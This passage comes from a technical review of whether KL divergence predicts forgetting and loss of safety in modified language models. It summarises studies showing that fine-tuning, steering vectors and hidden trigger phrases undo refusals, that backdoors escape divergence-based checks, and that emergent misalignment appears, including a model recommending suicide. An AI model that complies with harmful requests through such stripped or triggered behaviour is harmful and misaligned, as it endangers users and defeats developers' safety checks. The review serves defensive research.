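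The error for a new model would probably be larger, because the curve was fitted to the same runs used to evaluate it. None of these studies fitted a curve to some models and tasks and reported its errors on others. Shenfeld and colleagues come closest by showing that two different SFT labellings of the digits gave the same curve, but both used the same network and the same earlier task.

KL is more useful for choosing among versions of one model trained on one task, especially when their KLs differ widely. If two checkpoints score the same on the new task but one has drifted twenty times as far as the other, the one that drifted less is probably the better choice. When checkpoints have similar KLs, a developer needs benchmarks to choose between them.

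### One model, two very different KLs

In Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the choice of token completely changed the result. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a secret password, told it never to reveal the password, and collected prompts designed to extract it. To forecast the worst leak among many prompts from a small test, they fitted a line to the highest test scores and extended it. Their method trains the model until these forecasts become accurate. They compared it with SFT that only lowered the probability of leaking.

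Both methods made the worst leak far less likely, but their side effects differed. Qwen3 can reason in a "thinking" block before it replies, and a developer can switch this off. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the mean KL between the trained and original models for one token on ordinary prompts, both with thinking on and with it off. They then had the models answer 16 ordinary prompts with thinking on.

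| Measurement | Forecast training | SFT | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL at the first reply token, thinking off | 1.35 nats | 2.44 nats | 0 |
| Mean KL at the first generated token, thinking on | 0.0064 nats | 0.95 nats | 0 |
| Normal replies out of 16, thinking on | 14 to 16 | 0 to 9 | 15 |

The ranges cover ten training runs for the forecast method and five for SFT. A reply counted as normal if the model finished thinking and gave an answer that didn't loop.

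One model replied as normally as the original, and the other was close to useless. From the first row alone, a developer would expect both to be badly altered, one somewhat more than the other. The values in the second row, which come from the same mode as the test, differ by a factor of about 150. So the model that replied normally had a KL of 1.35 nats at one token but had barely changed in the mode where it was tested.

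The SFT models most often failed by finishing their reasoning and then ending their turn without a reply. This happened long after the first token, so even the second row doesn't measure it. The early KL happened to be high in the models that failed later, but a model could match the original's first token perfectly and still stop at the wrong moment.

That seems to have happened with a penalty as well. In early runs on real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum penalised KL at the first generated token, which normally just opens the thinking block. The replies collapsed under both training methods. Later runs penalised KL at the first token of the reply and used a gentler form of forecast training, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Their mean KL at the first reply token was 0.052 nats. Because both the penalty and the training changed, the runs don't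 show how much each contributed.

### No direct test of the tail

None of these studies compared mean KL with a high percentile or a maximum as a predictor of forgetting. The closest evidence is the compression study by Nikolić and colleagues, in which the 99th percentile predicted overall scores about as well as the mean did, but neither could rank the good models.

Mean divergence may well be adequate for predicting benchmark scores, which are also averages. A tail statistic would be most likely to outperform it at predicting rare, severe failures, such as when a model answers most requests normally but gives no response to requests in one language.

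Testing this would take far more than the 100 examples Chen and colleagues used. Extending a line from the highest values in a small sample is a risky substitute. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the chance that a reply to a toxic prompt would begin with an offensive word, and their estimate for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven unmodified models they tested. A line fitted to common prompts can't account for a rare kind of prompt missing from the sample, and the same would apply to a line fitted to per-prompt KLs.

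A useful study would record the KL for every prompt and token, from both old and new tasks, along with failures on individual prompts and average scores. Researchers would choose the curve using one set of models and test it on others. Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment would be an easy place to start, since each of its roughly 500 runs per method already produces a separate divergence for every image.

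## Does divergence predict unsafe behaviour?

A model can also lose its ability to refuse dangerous requests when developers modify it. Unlike skill at mathematics or coding, refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a response, and average divergence over the whole response gives those words very little weight.

### Where safety training acts

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models, each with about 7 billion parameters, with their base models. The safety-trained Llama model began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then computed KL(modified‖reference) at each token of harmful answers that another model had written to the same requests, using the base model as the reference. The divergence was much higher at the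 first few tokens than at later ones.

An early peak is weak evidence by itself, because reinforcement learning for reasoning also changes the opening tokens most. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers tested base models without safety training, which gave harmful responses to 69% (Llama) and 85% (Gemma) of the requests. When they made every response start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2% and 1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing the opening.

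Training also provides little pressure to change what the model writes after the opening of a response. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so the reward rarely corrects what would follow one.

Suppose a model opens its response to harmful requests with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and a modification makes the two equally likely. Compliance rises from 1% to 50% of these requests. KL(modified‖reference) at the first token is 1.6 nats. If nothing else changes, the mean per-token KL over a 325-token response is only 0.005 nats, half the drift of model A in the earlier example. The 99th percentile is zero, because the first token makes up 0.3% of the response.

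Training that removes a model's safety changes the same tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on 100 harmful answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 88% in six steps, and the KL from the safety-trained model rose most at the start of the response. To protect the opening, they multiplied the usual update for each token by

2 / ( 1 + (modified probability / reference probability)^β )

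where the reference is now the safety-trained model. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more probable. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. A token that has become ten times as probable therefore gets 48% of the normal update in first position, 2% in the next four and 89% after that.

The table shows the results for the Llama model, in per cent.

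| Training data | Harmful responses, ordinary training | Harmful responses, protected opening | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Strong limits on five tokens preserved most of the model's safety and noticeably reduced performance only in mathematics. Ordinary training on the three harmless tasks hardly affected the Gemma model's safety, so the size of the problem varies between models. Both models are old, and newer safety training may extend further into the response.

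### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

Steering can disturb the same few tokens even when its purpose has nothing to do with safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors from harmless data, one to make models more willing to comply with requests and the other to make them write in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked as intended on three Llama and Gemma models. On the Gemma model, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 69% to 81%.

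Both vectors also made all three models answer more harmful requests from a set of 400. The compliance vector raised the share that Llama 3 answered from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama 2's share from zero to 11.5%, although formatting has no obvious connection with refusal.

The researchers measured the token KL between the steered and original models on harmful and harmless responses. The KL was highest in the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, then quickly settled at a lower level. They argue that steering moves probability from refusals to compliant or structured openings, and that the rest of the response follows from the opening. A JSON response, for example, has to begin with a bracket or similar symbol, so it can't open with "Sorry".

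This explanation fits the measurements, but the vectors also changed how the models represented the requests. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, about 60% of the steered harmful requests fell on the side where harmless ones normally lie. Such plots can distort distances, so that percentage is only rough. Xiong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random vectors stopped models from refusing, so some of the damage may come from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction.

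A steering budget set on neutral sentences could miss this effect, because the disturbance was greatest on harmful requests. In a preliminary test, adding harmful requests to the data used to build the compliance vector reduced the damage and kept the benefit.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Training a model on wrong answers in a single area, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in many others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes this effect, known as emergent misalignment. A company that lets customers train its models might therefore want a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing in advance what the customers' data will teach.

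Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as one such defence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of four areas. The penalty was 0.1 times KL(modified‖reference), measured on the training data. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to the training and questions from the area it had trained on. A second language model scored the responses, and coherent responses that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misconduct.

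The last column in each half of the table below shows results for a rival method, which mixes in 5% of ordinary, harmless examples. The examples are ones to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the original model does, and they exclude refusals. All figures are percentages of responses.

| Training data | Broad misconduct: no defence | KL penalty | Added examples | Narrow misconduct: no defence | KL penalty | Added examples |
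|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut broad misconduct by about 91% in every area. It also cut incoherent responses to the general questions from 11–23% to 0.5–2.3%. But the model learned much less of what the data taught, with narrow misconduct falling by 31–62%. The researchers used narrow misconduct to test whether a customer could still teach the model something unusual, and the added examples preserved that ability far better than the penalty did.

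Each figure comes from one training run, and such rates can depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misconduct almost at once, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers equalised response lengths.

Some of the KL penalty's benefit may come from less learning, as with the RLHF penalty that acted like early stopping. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping early avoided broad misconduct after training on insecure code. It didn't after training on reckless medical advice, because the misconduct appeared early and developed as the model learned the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no successful run that behaved better in general at a similar training loss. A KL penalty that prevents misconduct from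 medical data therefore probably does more than slow training.

### The cost to legitimate training

To see what the penalty does to harmless customers, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on three tasks without any bad advice.

| Task | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the usual symbols | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra with the symbols' meanings swapped | 30.0% to 37.7% | 0% to 1.0% |
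| Questions in Faroese | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 90.7% | 87.7% |

The penalty completely prevented the model from learning that a plus sign might now mean "multiply". The reference model assigns almost no probability to the correct answers in that task, and KL(modified‖reference) is most sensitive to that kind of change. But the formula alone doesn't explain such a complete failure. For a single token with a reference probability of one in a million, the best trade-off between the training loss and the penalty, at a weight of 0.1, would still raise the probability to about 69%. The penalty's scaling or the length of training may also have mattered.

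Faroese is a more realistic test because few models have been trained on much of it, and the penalty did no harm there. A company could reasonably conclude that most customers wouldn't notice the penalty, but that training might not work at all for customers with very unusual tasks.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) limit a more specific kind of drift. They found 20 internal features of a Llama model that could switch misconduct on or off, and penalised training only for pushing those features in the harmful direction. Without this penalty, training on bad financial advice raised broad misconduct from zero to 40%. Across six kinds of training data, the penalty at one setting removed 93% of the misconduct and reduced learning of the narrow task by only 4%. A KL penalty, at the strengths they tried, gave a worse trade-off between preventing misconduct and learning the task, probably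 because it also restrains the changes the customer wants.

Under the narrower limit, the misconduct gradually returned when training continued for more passes through the data, apparently through other features in the same layers. Blocking the newly found features as well kept it lower.

### Keeping bad advice in its place

A developer can also apply the KL penalty to text other than the training data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medical questions. They applied the KL penalty to about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses, so the model could change its medical answers as long as it stayed close to the original on those examples.

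Of the seven methods compared, the KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of bad medical advice and good behaviour elsewhere. Adding the same 300 examples to the training data made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour but made the model worse at the medical task. One likely reason the KL penalty worked better is that it uses the original model's full probabilities at every token, whereas ordinary training uses only the one token in the example. No method avoided the trade-off completely, although longer training with the KL penalty reduced it.

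Kaczér and colleagues report that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2026) also found this, but a little further training without the penalty brought the broad misconduct back. They explain that misconduct spreads so easily because becoming bad in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming bad on one subject only. If so, a limit on the size of the weight change could favour the broadly misaligned model, which is the more dangerous one. A KL limit on a variety of ordinary prompts would instead favour the narrowly misaligned model, because only the broad change alters the answers to those prompts.

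### Safety scores fall as KL grows

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* examines the relation between KL and safety across many training runs. The researchers gave Mistral and Qwen models safety training, then trained them on school mathematics with a wide range of learning rates and other settings. Reward-model scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the mean KL from the safety-trained model grew, though they fell less in larger models. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness collapsed in every model.

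The association is clear, but it may mostly reflect how hard each model was trained, as with the sweeps in research on forgetting. A ceiling of 0.3 nats per token would also be a poor safety limit, because the safety score was already falling before helpfulness collapsed.

The paper's remedy is to make the original safety training more resistant to later drift. It imagines an adversary that may change the model, within a KL budget averaged over prompts, to get the lowest possible reward. The adversary's best choice is the exponential tilting formula from RLHF with the sign of the reward reversed, so bad responses become more probable. Safety training then maximises

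robust reward = −λ × ln( average of exp(−reward / λ) )

where λ is the price the adversary pays per nat. A lower λ allows it to move further.

Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and zero otherwise. Ordinary training favours the second model because its average is 0.9. With λ at 0.2, the adversary could make the second model fail 94% of the time, and its robust reward is 0.45. The first model's robust reward is still 0.8, because it has no bad responses for the adversary to make more likely. For small budgets, the robust reward is roughly the average reward minus the standard deviation times √(2 × KL budget), so the method favours consistent models.

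Models trained this way refused more harmful requests after later training on instructions or mathematics than models trained with GRPO did. They did not refuse more because they had learned less, since the robust Mistral model scored 56.2% on the new task after the mathematics training and the GRPO version scored 55.5%. The method also reduced the loss of other abilities. When the researchers trained two mathematics models to write code, accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.0% to 64.5% for the robust model and to 42.3% for the GRPO model, with almost equal coding scores.

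The comparison also shows that two models can drift equally far and end up with different levels of safety, depending on how they were trained beforehand. The GRPO models had higher safety scores at a small KL from their starting points, while the robust models had higher scores at a larger KL.

The theory is less precise than it seems. The paper calculates that λ should be between 0.09 and 0.35 for KL budgets of 0.02 to 0.3 nats, a range that includes 0.2, the best value in its safety experiments. But the derivation limits the KL over a whole response, while those budgets are per token. For 100-token responses, the same formula would give a λ between 0.009 and 0.035, so the match may be partly coincidence. The adversary's budget and the reward are also averages over prompts, so the method gives little protection against a severe failure on a very rare prompt.

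### Safer models that have drifted further

Some of the best safety training increases divergence, so a developer who assumes that less divergence means more safety would reject it. Qi and colleagues trained their Llama model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier responses to them. This considerably raised the KL divergence from the base model at the later tokens of harmful answers.

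The extra training also made the model much safer. When a response already began with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 42% to 57% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% after the training. The model's win rate on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. A tight limit on divergence from the base model would have prevented much of this improvement.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different measure, how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. Its method, which presents training examples in stages, suppressed these tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The resulting models were also harder to push into completing an unsafe response that had already begun.

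### Hidden triggers and inherited faults

A model close to its reference can still be unsafe, for two reasons. The first is that it may have a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues trained a Gemma model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a particular phrase. The trained model gave harmful responses 2.0% of the time without the phrase, almost the same as the 1.8% before training, and 82.3% of the time with it.

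If the developer doesn't know the trigger phrase, no summary of the divergence is likely to reveal it. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, a sample of 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one. Even a perfectly measured mean divergence could be small, because the bound on rare behaviours allows it. Protecting the first five tokens during training cut the triggered rate to 1.9% for Gemma and from 90.9% to 10.9% for Llama. The developer doesn't need to know the phrase to use this method, because it limits the update on every training example.

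A modified model can also be close to a reference that was unsafe to begin with. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. Nobody had known about this behaviour. A perfect copy of that model would have zero divergence from it and the same fault. Training the model on harmless data written by people made the fault worse, so a developer who measured only the change would have underestimated the total risk.

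### Choosing the measurement prompts

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice between a mean and a tail statistic. The table uses the earlier example of a model that now answers half of all harmful requests, with "Sorry" and "Sure" equally likely at the first token. The calculation assumes that every response has 325 tokens and that nothing else has changed.

| Measurement prompts | Mean KL | 99.9th percentile | Maximum in the sample | Mean at the first token |
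|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 0.005 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| One harmful request in 100 | 0.00005 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary requests only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the maximum divergence is zero on ordinary requests, but a plain average is enough to reveal the change on harmful requests if it covers only the first token.

The measured divergence depends on the responses used as well as the requests. A safety-trained model almost always opens with a refusal, so its own responses hardly ever show what it would do after a harmful opening. If Qi and colleagues had measured KL on those responses, the deeper safety training they tested would have looked like a very small change. The change showed up because they measured KL on harmful answers written by another model.

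It is also not enough to measure divergence on plainly worded harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The steered models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests that resembled the ones used to build the steering vectors. But they complied substantially more often when harmful requests came in forms designed to get round safety training, even with vectors built to preserve refusals. A divergence budget measured on the plain requests would have missed this, as the refusal counts on those requests did.

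Developers can predict to some extent which prompts emergent misalignment will affect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts from real conversations that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's hidden state was from the average for the training data. After training, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. For the models without the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

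That figure overstates how well the distance predicts a single response. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that gave the best correlation. But other work is consistent with their result. Zhang and colleagues predicted alignment scores from hidden states recorded before the training, and *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misconduct spreads more readily to prompts structured like the training data.

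Format is part of that similarity. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of broad misconduct fell by 52.5% on average. A developer who trains a model on advice should therefore measure divergence on prompts that include many requests for advice on other subjects.

The prompts on which a penalty is measured also matter. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on mathematics problems in which users always proposed the right answer. The model became more likely to agree with wrong answers too. Examples from the same kind of mathematics prevented this on those problems, but examples from more distant subjects did not.

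Even when a developer has suitable harmful requests to test with, KL can give an earlier warning than counting harmful responses. If a modification raises the probability of opening with "Sure" from 0.01% to 1%, a test with one response to each of 100 harmful requests has a 37% chance of containing no such opening. The KL at the first token, computed from the full probabilities, is 0.036 nats on each request. The developer still has to check which openings became more probable.
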